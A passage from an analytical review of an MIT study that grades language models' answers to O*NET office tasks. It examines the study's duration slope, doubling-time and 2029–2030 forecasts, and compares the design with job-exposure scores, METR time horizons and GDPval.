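If the variation in the second part has a particular bell-like shape, the result is exactly the logistic curve, with a slope of minus gamma divided by sigma. A flat curve can therefore mean that long tasks contain few extra dependent steps, or that how far a model gets depends heavily on luck.

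If gamma is 1, a slope of -0.31 would require a sigma so large that the middle half of a language model's attempts ended anywhere within a range of about ten million to one, and no real language model is that erratic. If gamma is 0.1, the range is about five to one, which is believable. So if the mathematical model is right, the tasks in this study gain very few dependent steps as they get longer.

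That could be true of office work itself, or it could result from the test, which compresses short and long tasks to about the same size. Sigma is ambiguous too, because it absorbs every other source of unpredictability, including disagreement between workers. The researchers describe the model as only one possible explanation and say their results don't depend on it.

### Stricter pass marks

Raising the pass mark to 8 (average quality) or 9 (superior quality) lowers the curve but hardly changes its shape. The April slopes are -0.31, -0.30 and -0.23, which give these success rates:

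| Task duration | 7 or more | 8 or more | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69% | 58% | 31% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 50% | 27% |
| 1,000 minutes | 54% | 43% | 22% |

The flat shape therefore doesn't depend on choosing a pass mark of 7, but any estimate of how long a task models can handle does. In April, the researchers reported that the best models of mid-2024 reached a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours. With a pass mark of 8, that figure drops to nine minutes. When a curve is this flat, lowering it slightly makes the task length at which it crosses 50% much shorter.

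### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues also fitted separate curves for large and small models, and for models released before and after the start of 2025. The advantage in percentage points, calculated from their coefficients, is:

| | 10-minute tasks | 1,000-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Large over small, April | 10 | 7 |
| Large over small, July | 10 | 6 |
| New over old, April | 7 | 8 |
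| New over old, July | 8 | 9 |

Larger models outperform smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones, while newer models outperform older ones by about the same amount on both. This similar improvement across task lengths is the core of the "rising tide" argument, and it holds at all three pass marks. The researchers suggest that doing well on long tasks may require extra training in how to combine many short steps, which size alone doesn't provide.

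The April text describes large models as having "only modest improvements" on longer tasks. This overstates the contrast, because a 7-point advantage is not much smaller than a 10-point one.

When the researchers estimated the effects of model size and release date together, the advantage of newer models on a task of median length shrank by about a fifth in April and a sixth in July. The advantage was still about equal on short and long tasks.

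### Job families

The researchers fitted the curve separately for each of the 22 job families, with standard errors in brackets here:

| Job family | Ratings, April | Slope, April | Ratings, July | Slope, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Care and Service | 485 | -0.93 (0.27) | 1,770 | -0.39 (0.11) |
| Architecture and Engineering | 580 | -0.45 (0.18) | 2,725 | -0.34 (0.08) |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | -0.25 (0.09) | 5,755 | -0.29 (0.06) |
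| Management | 1,920 | -0.31 (0.10) | 6,510 | -0.28 (0.06) |
| Life, Physical and Social Science | 595 | -0.18 (0.16) | 3,750 | -0.24 (0.07) |
| Community and Social Service | 720 | -0.25 (0.16) | 2,015 | -0.24 (0.11) |
| Sales | 855 | -0.25 (0.15) | 2,965 | -0.18 (0.08) |
| Arts, Design, Sports and Media | 1,035 | -0.41 (0.12) | 3,955 | -0.18 (0.06) |
| Business and Financial Operations | 1,475 | -0.20 (0.12) | 5,925 | -0.18 (0.06) |
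| Protective Service | 210 | 0.16 (0.22) | 925 | -0.15 (0.12) |
| Education and Library | 1,615 | -0.28 (0.14) | 6,050 | -0.15 (0.06) |
| Office and Administrative Support | 1,865 | -0.17 (0.10) | 5,680 | -0.14 (0.07) |
| Transportation | 245 | -0.02 (0.25) | 1,110 | -0.10 (0.14) |
| Healthcare Practitioners | 1,395 | -0.20 (0.12) | 5,235 | -0.06 (0.07) |
| Construction and Extraction | 210 | 0.23 (0.32) | 665 | -0.04 (0.18) |
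| Production | 185 | -0.11 (0.27) | 1,425 | -0.03 (0.14) |
| Food Preparation and Serving | 835 | -0.01 (0.17) | 1,275 | -0.01 (0.12) |
| Healthcare Support | 475 | -0.12 (0.23) | 1,060 | 0.05 (0.18) |
| Installation, Maintenance and Repair | 120 | -0.13 (0.58) | 920 | 0.06 (0.19) |
| Building and Grounds Cleaning | 140 | 0.04 (0.31) | 355 | 0.07 (0.25) |
| Legal | 250 | -0.04 (0.32) | 600 | 0.07 (0.20) |
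| Farming, Fishing and Forestry | 40 | 0.72 (0.79) | 175 | 0.21 (0.43) |

Personal care shows how unstable the estimates for small groups are. In April its slope, based on 97 survey sessions, was -0.93, meaning that a tenfold increase in duration would lower success from 60% to 37%. The preprint called it a notable exception to the rising tide. In July, with 354 sessions, the slope was -0.39, and the same increase would lower success only to 50%. The steepest of 22 noisy estimates is likely to be steep partly by luck, so it was likely to move closer to the others as more data came in.

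A slope close to zero can be equally misleading. The July result for legal work is compatible with anything from a steeper-than-average fall to a clear rise. In April, the researchers could distinguish the slope from zero in six families. With more data, they could do so in 11, so some of the families that looked flat in April had too few ratings to show a slope.

The published numbers don't support the April preprint's claim that the slopes "differ sharply across job families". A standard statistical test compares the spread of the 22 slopes with the spread that sampling error alone would produce. Using the slopes and standard errors in the table, the test gives about 22 for April and 29 for July. Chance alone would give about 21 on average, and only a value above 33 would be good evidence of real differences. Families may still differ, but the study hasn't shown it, so the researchers'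 explanation that some kinds of work have more tightly linked steps is premature.

Success rates differ much more clearly than slopes do. The highest in July was 69%, for installation and repair. In his article about the July data, Murray gives it as "more than 70%", which appears to be the April figure.

These differences between occupations also account for part of the overall slope. In July, engineering tasks took 21 hours on average and models passed 55% of the time, while healthcare support tasks took 1.3 hours and models passed 68% of the time. Comparing the two would make long tasks look harder even if duration had no effect within either field. When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope was flatter still, at -0.22 in April and -0.17 in July. These figures are more relevant to someone wondering whether AI will handle the longer parts of their own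 job. At the July slope, a 60% success rate falls by about 4 points when a task takes ten times as long.

### The yearly trend and the doubling time

To measure progress over time, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date to the equation and fitted it to frontier models only. The April result was:

log-odds = 0.650 - 0.387 × log10(minutes) + 0.369 × years since 1 January 2023

Each year of progress adds 0.369 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of passes to failures by 1.45. That raises a success rate of 60% to about 68%. The gain is smaller when the rate is already high, so a rate of 90% would rise only to 93%.

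The equation assumes that the slope doesn't change as models improve. The researchers tested this by letting the slope vary with release date and found no clear change in either version. The test isn't very sensitive, though. The July data are compatible with a curve that gets about a tenth steeper each year or more than a quarter flatter.

The same equation gives a doubling time, which is how long it takes for new models to achieve the same success rate on tasks twice as long. Doubling the duration adds log10(2), or 0.301, to the log10 term, which lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × 0.387 = 0.116. Progress raises the log-odds by 0.369 a year, so it offsets this drop in 0.116 / 0.369 = 0.32 years, or 3.8 months.

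This rapid doubling comes largely from the flat curve. If longer tasks are barely harder, a small improvement is enough for models to achieve the same success rate on tasks twice as long. With the same yearly improvement in log-odds, the doubling time would be one month if the slope were -0.1 and almost 11 months if it were -1.08, as in METR's data.

In the July results, the doubling time is 2.7 months at a pass mark of 7, 2.4 months at 8 and 1.6 months at 9, and the researchers conclude that progress is even faster at higher quality. But progress is slower at higher quality when measured by the time the failure rate takes to halve, which they report as 2.2 to 2.8 years at 7 and 3.2 to 4.5 years at 9. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is also the better measure for readers to use. In April that change was 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

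### Which models count as frontier models

The trend depends on which models the researchers count as the best available at each point. In April they named three frontier models for the second quarter of 2024 (Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B) and nine for the third quarter of 2025. The list includes some cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The researchers give no rule for choosing frontier models in either version. In July they described them as the best-performing models of each period but didn't say by what measure.

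Mertens and colleagues repeated the April analysis with a stricter list of one to four models per quarter. Qwen 2 72B was the only model for the second quarter of 2024, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the two for the third quarter of 2025. The doubling time rose from 3.8 to 4.4 months, and its 90% confidence interval widened from 2.9–4.6 months to 2.5–6.2, so the two estimates are compatible. Removing the frontier restriction also made little difference. Across all 41 models in July, the yearly gain in log-odds was 0.382, compared with 0.411 for the frontier models.

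The study did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, or o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released in preview that September. Both were among the strongest models of their time. Leaving them out makes the 2024 frontier look weaker than it was, which would make the improvement up to 2025 look too large.

The confidence intervals don't account for any of this, or for the trend being based on only about 20 models. If a few of the 2025 models write in a style that workers like, collecting thousands more ratings won't reveal it.

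### Does the abstract match the equation?

According to the April abstract, models completed three- to four-hour tasks with a success rate of about 50% in the second quarter of 2024, rising to about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. For tasks of that length, the published equation gives 55% to 58% in the second quarter of 2024, rather than about 50%. The researchers' forecast chart starts its 50% line at nine-hour tasks, which corresponds to around February 2024. For that date, the equation gives 53% to 55% for three- to four-hour tasks.

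The end point of 65% fits the equation well. The abstract therefore implies a rise of 15 points, compared with about 11 from the equation, which makes progress look roughly a third faster. Mertens and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 50% may come from the separate curves they fitted for each quarter. The curve for early 2024 is based on only three models and could easily fall a few points below the overall trend.

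The figures in the July abstract match the July equation. The abstract gives a success rate of about 60% for 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The equation, 0.438 - 0.308 × log10(minutes) + 0.411 × years, gives 60% and 71%.

### Forecasts for 2029 and 2030

To forecast a success rate, the researchers put a future date into the equation and assume that the yearly gain stays the same. A task of three hours is 180 minutes, and mid-2029 is 6.5 years after the start of 2023:

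0.650 - 0.387 × 2.255 + 0.369 × 6.5 = 2.18

That means 8.8 passes for every failure, or a success rate of 90%. The July equation gives 92%. For other durations in mid-2029, the two equations give:

| Task duration | April equation | July equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 92% |
| 1 week | 82% | 87% |

In April, Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029. In July they changed this to 88% to 97% by 2030. Most of the increase comes from the extra year. For a three-hour task, the April forecast is 90% for mid-2029 and 93% for mid-2030, and using the July equation raises the mid-2030 figure by less than 2 percentage points.

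The main results of the two versions compare as follows:

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Duration slope, all models | -0.31 | -0.27 |
| Duration slope, frontier models | -0.39 | -0.31 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds, frontier models | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Time for failures to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Forecast for most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

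The doubling time changed the most, and about two-thirds of that change comes from the flatter slope. The actual pace of improvement rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance.

Given the sampling error in the April trend, the forecast success rate for a three-hour task in mid-2029 could be anywhere from about 86% to 92%. The bigger uncertainty is whether a trend measured on about two years of models will hold for another four years. Even if it does, the forecast depends more on the shape of the curve as success approaches 100%, where the study has no data.

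The researchers checked this with a different curve, the complementary log-log, and found similar forecasts. But the coefficients they print for it match the observed 60% only if the curve approaches 100% faster than the logistic curve does. Their "first fatal error" argument, which assumes that mistakes arrive at a constant rate, implies the mirror image of the curve they fitted, which approaches 100% more slowly. If all three curves have the same success rate and pace of progress at the start of 2025, the forecast for a three-hour task in mid-2029 is 90% with the logistic curve, 94% with the fitted curve and 88% with its mirror image. Models usually succeed in all three forecasts, but an employer who has to deal with the failures would see twice as many with the mirror image as with the fitted curve.

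Near-perfect performance is much further away on all of these curves. For three-hour tasks, the April equation reaches 99% in early 2036 and the July equation in late 2034. At that stage, each tenfold reduction in failures takes about six years. These dates are best read as a rough indication that near-perfect performance is not close.

### Is the forecast an upper bound?

Mertens and colleagues call their forecasts an "upper bound" because the forecasts assume that progress will continue at its recent pace, and the researchers expect it to slow for three reasons. Developers have already increased the computing power used for training by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in training methods may be slowing. Physical limits will make it harder to build faster chips.

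These are good reasons to expect a slowdown at some point, but an upper bound also requires that progress can't speed up, and the equation doesn't rule out a speed-up. If the yearly gain in log-odds rose from 0.37 to 0.5 from 2026 onwards, a three-hour task would reach about 93% by mid-2029 instead of 90%.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the first two reasons. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had estimated. If he is right, the cost of computing is less of an obstacle than the MIT researchers assumed, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also published a chart of Anthropic's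 pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Loss has kept falling, but nobody has worked out how a given fall affects a model's ability to produce usable hotel rotas or legal memos.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. AI that helps build its successors could speed up progress on all kinds of tasks. It is unclear how much this is already happening. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

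None of these sources measures success on ordinary office tasks, so they can't show that the forecast is too low. But they do show that "upper bound" is the wrong name for it. The forecast assumes constant progress, and actual success rates could be higher or lower.

Workers could already test the forecast by rating newer models. In November 2026, Thompson still put the success rate of the most capable models at about two-thirds, a figure based on models released by August 2025. For a model released in November 2026, the study's equations predict 77% (April) or 79% (July) on a task of 2.75 hours, the July median. If workers passed about 70% of such a model's answers, progress would have nearly stopped since 2025, while a pass rate of 90% would mean models had reached the level forecast for 2029 more than two years early.

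## How the design differs from scores of job exposure to AI

Paying workers to grade AI answers is slow and expensive. Most researchers who estimate how much AI could affect a task or job have done so without grading any AI output on that task. Their estimates are called exposure scores.

Exposure scores and success rates are both percentages, so readers can confuse them. For computer and mathematical jobs, Anthropic reports that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but that people's use of its model Claude covers only 33%. The MIT study's July success rate for the same jobs is 55.6%. All three figures can be right because they measure different things: what AI might speed up, what people use it for, and how often a worker would accept its answers.

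### Judging task descriptions

The most direct way to score exposure is to read a task description and judge whether AI would help. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, did this for the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET, and published a later version in the journal *Science* in 2024. They counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes a person without lowering quality. Each task got one of three labels:

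- **Direct exposure:** a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- **Exposure with software:** halving the time would take additional software built around the model.
- **No exposure:** neither would halve the time.

Human raters and GPT-4 labeled the tasks separately, and each labeled about 15% as directly exposed. Including tasks exposed only with additional software raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. To score a whole job, the researchers averaged the exposure of its tasks, counting those that need additional software as half exposed. They estimated that 80% of US workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, and 19% in jobs with at least half.

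The labels for individual tasks are less reliable than these totals suggest. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because both rated only about 15% of tasks as exposed.

The human raters also mostly judged general work activities without knowing which jobs they belonged to. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant emailing order confirmations. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who know the occupations, and the MIT group recruited such people.

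### Linking AI progress to human abilities

An older approach starts from what AI systems can do in general. O*NET lists the abilities that each occupation requires, such as understanding written text. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) linked advances in AI to these abilities and combined the links into one score per occupation. Tolan and colleagues (2021) connected AI's benchmark results to 59 kinds of work task through 14 cognitive abilities.

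Scores of this kind can be updated whenever AI improves on a benchmark, without anyone rereading thousands of task descriptions. But someone has to judge how relevant progress in, say, recognising photographs is to a human ability, and an error affects the score of every job that needs that ability.

The choice of method makes a large difference to the scores. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with earlier ones across about 680 occupations, the 2018 score by Felten and colleagues was mostly unrelated to theirs after controlling for several other measures. They suggest that scoring an occupation as a whole may give different results from adding up its tasks. The 2018 score also predates ChatGPT, so it couldn't reflect what language models can do.

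### Counting real conversations

AI companies can also look at what people use their products for. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic's researchers sorted O*NET's tasks into a tree with 12 main branches and 474 smaller ones. A language model then read summaries of Claude conversations, stripped of private details, and worked down the tree to match each summary with the task that fitted best. The researchers counted the conversations for each task and added up the counts by occupation.

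Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, went further and estimated how useful AI is to each job. They used 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and matched them to 332 work activities that many occupations share. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. For each activity that counts, they multiply three numbers:

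1. the share of conversations in which the AI completed the request
2. the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity
3. the activity's importance to the job.

The job's score is the sum of these products. Suppose a job consists of two equally important activities, and people use Copilot for only one of them. If Copilot completes 80% of those requests and handles a moderate part of the activity in half of the conversations, the job scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Computing, sales and office support were among the highest-scoring job groups in the data.

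The 2026 studies are closer to paid work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations from February 2026 with M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for businesses. At least 82% of Copilot use is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. But only 169 of the 332 activities passed the 0.05% threshold, and almost half of the activities that consultants do were missing.

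Anthropic has since combined usage data with the labels from Eloundou and colleagues in a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if AI could in theory speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. Cases where people hand Claude the whole task get full weight, and cases where Claude only assists get half. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in jobs that score zero. Anthropic also weights each task by its share of working time, whereas Mertens and colleagues count every O*NET task equally.

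### One task, four procedures

The comparison below uses the O*NET task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". Two entries are real results. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the task directly exposed, and Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. The other entries are illustrations of what each procedure would probably produce.

| Procedure | What it would record | What it would miss |
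|---|---|---|
| Judging the description | Fully exposed (real result) | Whether the AI's work is correct |
| Linking AI progress to abilities | One score for the whole occupation | Any difference between refills and the job's other tasks |
| Counting conversations | No use of Claude (real result) | Use of other products, and what Claude could do if asked |
| Grading answers, as in the MIT study | A score from 1 to 9 for each of five models | Whether a clinic could or would use the answer |

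In the MIT procedure, GPT-4 would first have to judge that a text model saves more than 10% of the time the task takes, which seems likely if others have labelled the task directly exposed. GPT-5 might then write a scenario in which a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets 13 months after their last appointment. The clinic requires an appointment every 12 months but allows a 30-day supply in the meantime. The model has to draft one message to the pharmacy and another to the patient.

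A medical assistant might give an 8 to an answer that approves a 30-day refill and offers an appointment, and a 2 to one that approves a full year. None of the other procedures would reveal this difference. But the scenario includes the date of the last appointment and the clinic's rule, which a real assistant would have to look up. The model also only drafts the approval, and someone with authority would still have to approve the refill. A high score would therefore be good evidence that AI can write the messages, but weak evidence that it can take over refills.

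### What graded answers add

The main advantage of grading is that it reveals mistakes nobody would predict from a task description. A person could reasonably judge that AI halves the time it takes to write restaurant bills and still not foresee that one model would overcharge two groups of guests for the same plate of calamari.

Grades also separate acceptable work from good work. Mertens and colleagues forecast that in 2030, 88–97% of answers will be usable, 85–96% will be of at least average quality, and 78–91% will be superior. An exposure label based on time saved at equal quality has no quality levels.

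Graded answers also make it easier to measure progress. The labels from Eloundou and colleagues describe language models as of early 2023, and Anthropic was still using them in 2026. Usage data are more current, but they mix changes in the models with changes in the users. During the nine months that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, the number of activities that made up three-quarters of users' requests rose from 20 to 28. Copilot may have improved, or people may have become more willing to try it on different activities. In the MIT study, old and new models answer the same kinds of scenario, so user habits can't explain the newer models' higher scores.

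Anthropic has begun to measure success too. For its January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), it asked Claude questions about transcripts of conversations from November 2025, including how successful Claude had been. Anthropic then used these success rates and each task's importance to adjust its estimate of how much of each job Claude can do. This method is much cheaper than hiring workers and covers requests that people really made, but it relies on Claude to assess its own work.

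Tomlinson and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to judge whether Copilot had completed each request. In a later check on other conversations, the model's agreement with two people was 0.29 and 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other at only 0.25, which suggests that people also find it hard to judge success from a transcript. How well the MIT workers agreed with each other is unknown, so their grades may be no more consistent.

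### A study that begins with an exposure score

The MIT study still relies partly on an exposure score, because GPT-4 screened tasks for exposure to decide which ones entered the study. The share of tasks that pass such a screen depends heavily on the time saving required. GPT-4 labelled 14% of tasks as directly exposed when Eloundou and colleagues required a 50% saving, and kept 62.6% when the MIT study required just over 10%. The MIT instructions also described a more capable model, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference.

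GPT-4's judgments also vary with the wording of its instructions. When Eloundou and colleagues gave it two versions of their instructions, its judgments of direct exposure differed for 9% of tasks, which is a lot when only about 14% count as exposed. Mertens and colleagues haven't reported such a test. Their lower threshold may make the screen more or less sensitive to wording, and repeating the screen with different instructions would show how many tasks are classified differently.

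Models did best in the job families with the least text work, so ranking jobs by success rate almost reverses their ranking by exposure. Comparing whole jobs requires both measures, which can be combined by multiplying the share of tasks that passed the screen by the July success rate. This gives about 52% for computing, 42% for legal work, 24% for food service and 12% for construction, which is much closer to the exposure ranking. These percentages are rough because the calculation treats every rejected task as a failure and every O*NET task as equally important.

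### The case for exposure scores

The best argument for exposure scores is their coverage. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 label every O*NET task, including physical ones. After ten months of surveys, Mertens and colleagues had grades for 6,648 tasks, or 35% of O*NET's list, all involving text. A government that wants to know which regions or age groups AI might affect needs a score for every occupation, even if the scores are rough.

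Exposure scores also cost less to update than the MIT study, which requires paying workers again to judge each new generation of models. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), for example, uses freely available models to match chats to O*NET tasks, so researchers outside the large AI companies can do the same with any collection of chats.

The early judgements have held up fairly well. The scores that Tomlinson and colleagues calculated from real use have a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tomlinson's team found that the earlier scores had underestimated AI's relevance to some jobs, such as proofreading and software development.

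Anthropic reports that 97% of the Claude use it observed involves tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had labelled as exposed. If people used Claude equally for all O*NET tasks, the figure would be about half. Part of this difference comes from the method, though, because a text conversation is unlikely to be matched to a physical task.

Usage data also have the advantage of showing people choosing to use AI, which no test can do. This seems to add information about jobs. Official US forecasts of job growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, but Anthropic found no such relationship for the theoretical labels alone. The link is weak, and it is with forecasts rather than actual job losses.

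Anthropic's usage data describe only people who use Claude. Claude is especially popular with programmers, and tasks that people do with ChatGPT or a hospital's own software won't appear in the counts. A low count can also mean that nobody has thought of trying AI for the task. Usage is the better guide to where AI is already changing work, but someone has to test AI to find out whether it could do a task that few people have given it.

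### From capability to adoption

The gap between 94% and 33% in computing jobs is one estimate of how far adoption lags behind capability. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the models' limits and to slow adoption, which can result from legal constraints, software requirements or the need for a person to check the work. The estimate is probably too large, because people also use other companies' products for some of the missing tasks.

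In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Computing workers made up about 30% of the respondents but only 4% of US employment, so the survey doesn't represent workers in general.

People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work did. Many said that AI lacks judgement and an understanding of context, or can't build trust or manage people. A self-contained scenario of 150 words leaves out much of this, so an experienced worker could approve most of a model's answers in the MIT study and still believe the model can do little of the job.

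A high success rate doesn't lead directly to automation. To automate the drug refills, for example, a clinic would have to connect the model to its patient records, comply with privacy and prescribing rules, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Economists call the expense of fitting a general technology to a particular workplace the last-mile cost. Mertens and colleagues leave it out of their estimates and warn that it could keep firms, especially small ones, from adopting AI.

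Members of the same group had already shown how much cost matters. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues examined about 1,000 tasks that computer vision could do, such as inspecting food for signs of spoilage. As Thompson and Saccocio explained in November 2026, automation would have saved firms money only on tasks that accounted for 23% of the wages paid for this work. A vision system costs about the same to build for a corner bakery as for a bread factory, but the bakery has far less labour to save.

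Language models need much less initial investment because firms can pay per use. That makes the 23% a poor estimate for office work, but firms still have to pay for setting up the model and checking its answers. Suppose a task takes a worker one hour at $30, a model succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker spends 15 minutes checking each answer and redoes the failures from scratch. The average time falls to 39 minutes, which saves $10.50 per task before the model's fee. If checking took more than 36 minutes, using the model would raise the cost of the task.

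If setting up the system costs $20,000, the firm has to complete about 1,900 tasks to recover the money. That takes four weeks for a firm that does 500 a week, but more than seven years for one that does five. The figures are invented, but they show how two firms could get the same success rate from the same model and sensibly make opposite decisions. Thompson explained more generally why the fixed costs of adopting AI favour large firms in an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*.

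Even when automating a task is profitable, the effect on the job depends on the worker's other tasks. A medical assistant who no longer handles refills still prepares patients for examinations. According to Thompson and Saccocio, satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, and their wages fell. When software took over proofreaders' routine checks, the remaining work required more expertise, and their wages rose.

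Employment data so far show little sign of large job losses in exposed occupations. Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among the most exposed US workers since late 2022. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the decline was barely statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their current jobs or gone back to school.

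## How the design differs from tests with fixed answers or human work samples

METR and OpenAI's GDPval also give AI systems work to do and check the results. METR uses research and software tasks that a program can score, while GDPval has professionals compare AI's work with a human colleague's. These differences in design help explain why the MIT study's flat curve conflicts with METR's steep one.

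### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks stop being useful once models can solve nearly everything in them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon to put weak early models and strong recent ones on one scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

Of their 170 tasks, 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds. In one of these, the person picks out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. In one that takes about an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The remaining seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

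To measure these times, METR had specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by large factors. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timings.

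The models worked as agents and made about eight attempts at each task. A program scored every attempt. For tasks with a range of possible scores, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. On the research problems, for example, a model had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve for each model:

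log-odds of success = steepness × (log of the model's horizon - log of the task's length)

A model's success rate is 50% on a task exactly as long as its horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed a later, larger set of METR's data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used the data to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time, rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. AI can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

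*BRIDGE* (2026) also criticizes the human times. It points out that METR's specialists knew the field but had no background on the particular task, and that estimates of human time become less reliable for open-ended work. It proposes predicting human time from model performance. That would save a lot of money, but the MIT group couldn't use it to study whether longer tasks are harder for models, because the predicted times would already depend on the models' success.

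### GDPval's comparison with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each, 44 in all. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, giving more weight to tasks that are relevant, important and frequent.

Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work a professional produced in response. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take several weeks.

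For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and people. Three experts judged each piece of work by a model. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, while a worker in the MIT study could read five answers of maximum length in about 15 minutes. Even with this care, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The experts judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the professional's. Claude did particularly well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

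The MIT study included no human work samples, so nobody knows how often its workers would have passed an answer written by a competent colleague. Models with a 60% success rate are far behind people if workers would have passed 98% of human answers, but close if they would have passed only 70%. Mixing a few hundred human answers in with the models' would have allowed the researchers to estimate this rate.

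Comparing a model with a person also has a drawback, because the model's work can be worse than an excellent professional's and still be usable. GDPval's 47.6% therefore can't be converted into a success rate like the MIT study's. Like the MIT scenarios, GDPval's requests include the information needed for the task. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of it, the models did worse, which supports the concern that self-contained scenarios make AI look more capable than it would be in a workplace.

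These GDPval scores are for models from 2025, and GDPval now has newer competitors. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. They have an interest in promoting their benchmark, but their choice of fields makes sense for comparing the best models. It would be a poor choice for the MIT group, who wanted to describe work in general.

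| | MIT study (July) | METR (2025) | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 O*NET tasks | 170 research and software tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations |
| Who wrote them | GPT-5 | METR and outside contributors | Experienced professionals |
| Human baseline | None | Timed attempts at most tasks | A professional's finished work |
| Tools | None reported | Models act as agents with tools | Files, plus web search and code for OpenAI's models |
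| Scoring | One worker's rating from 1 to 9 | A program, with a pass mark | Experts rank unlabelled work |
| Source of durations | The rating worker's estimate | Successful timed attempts, with estimates for 21 tasks | Professionals' estimates |

### Checking the disputed slope

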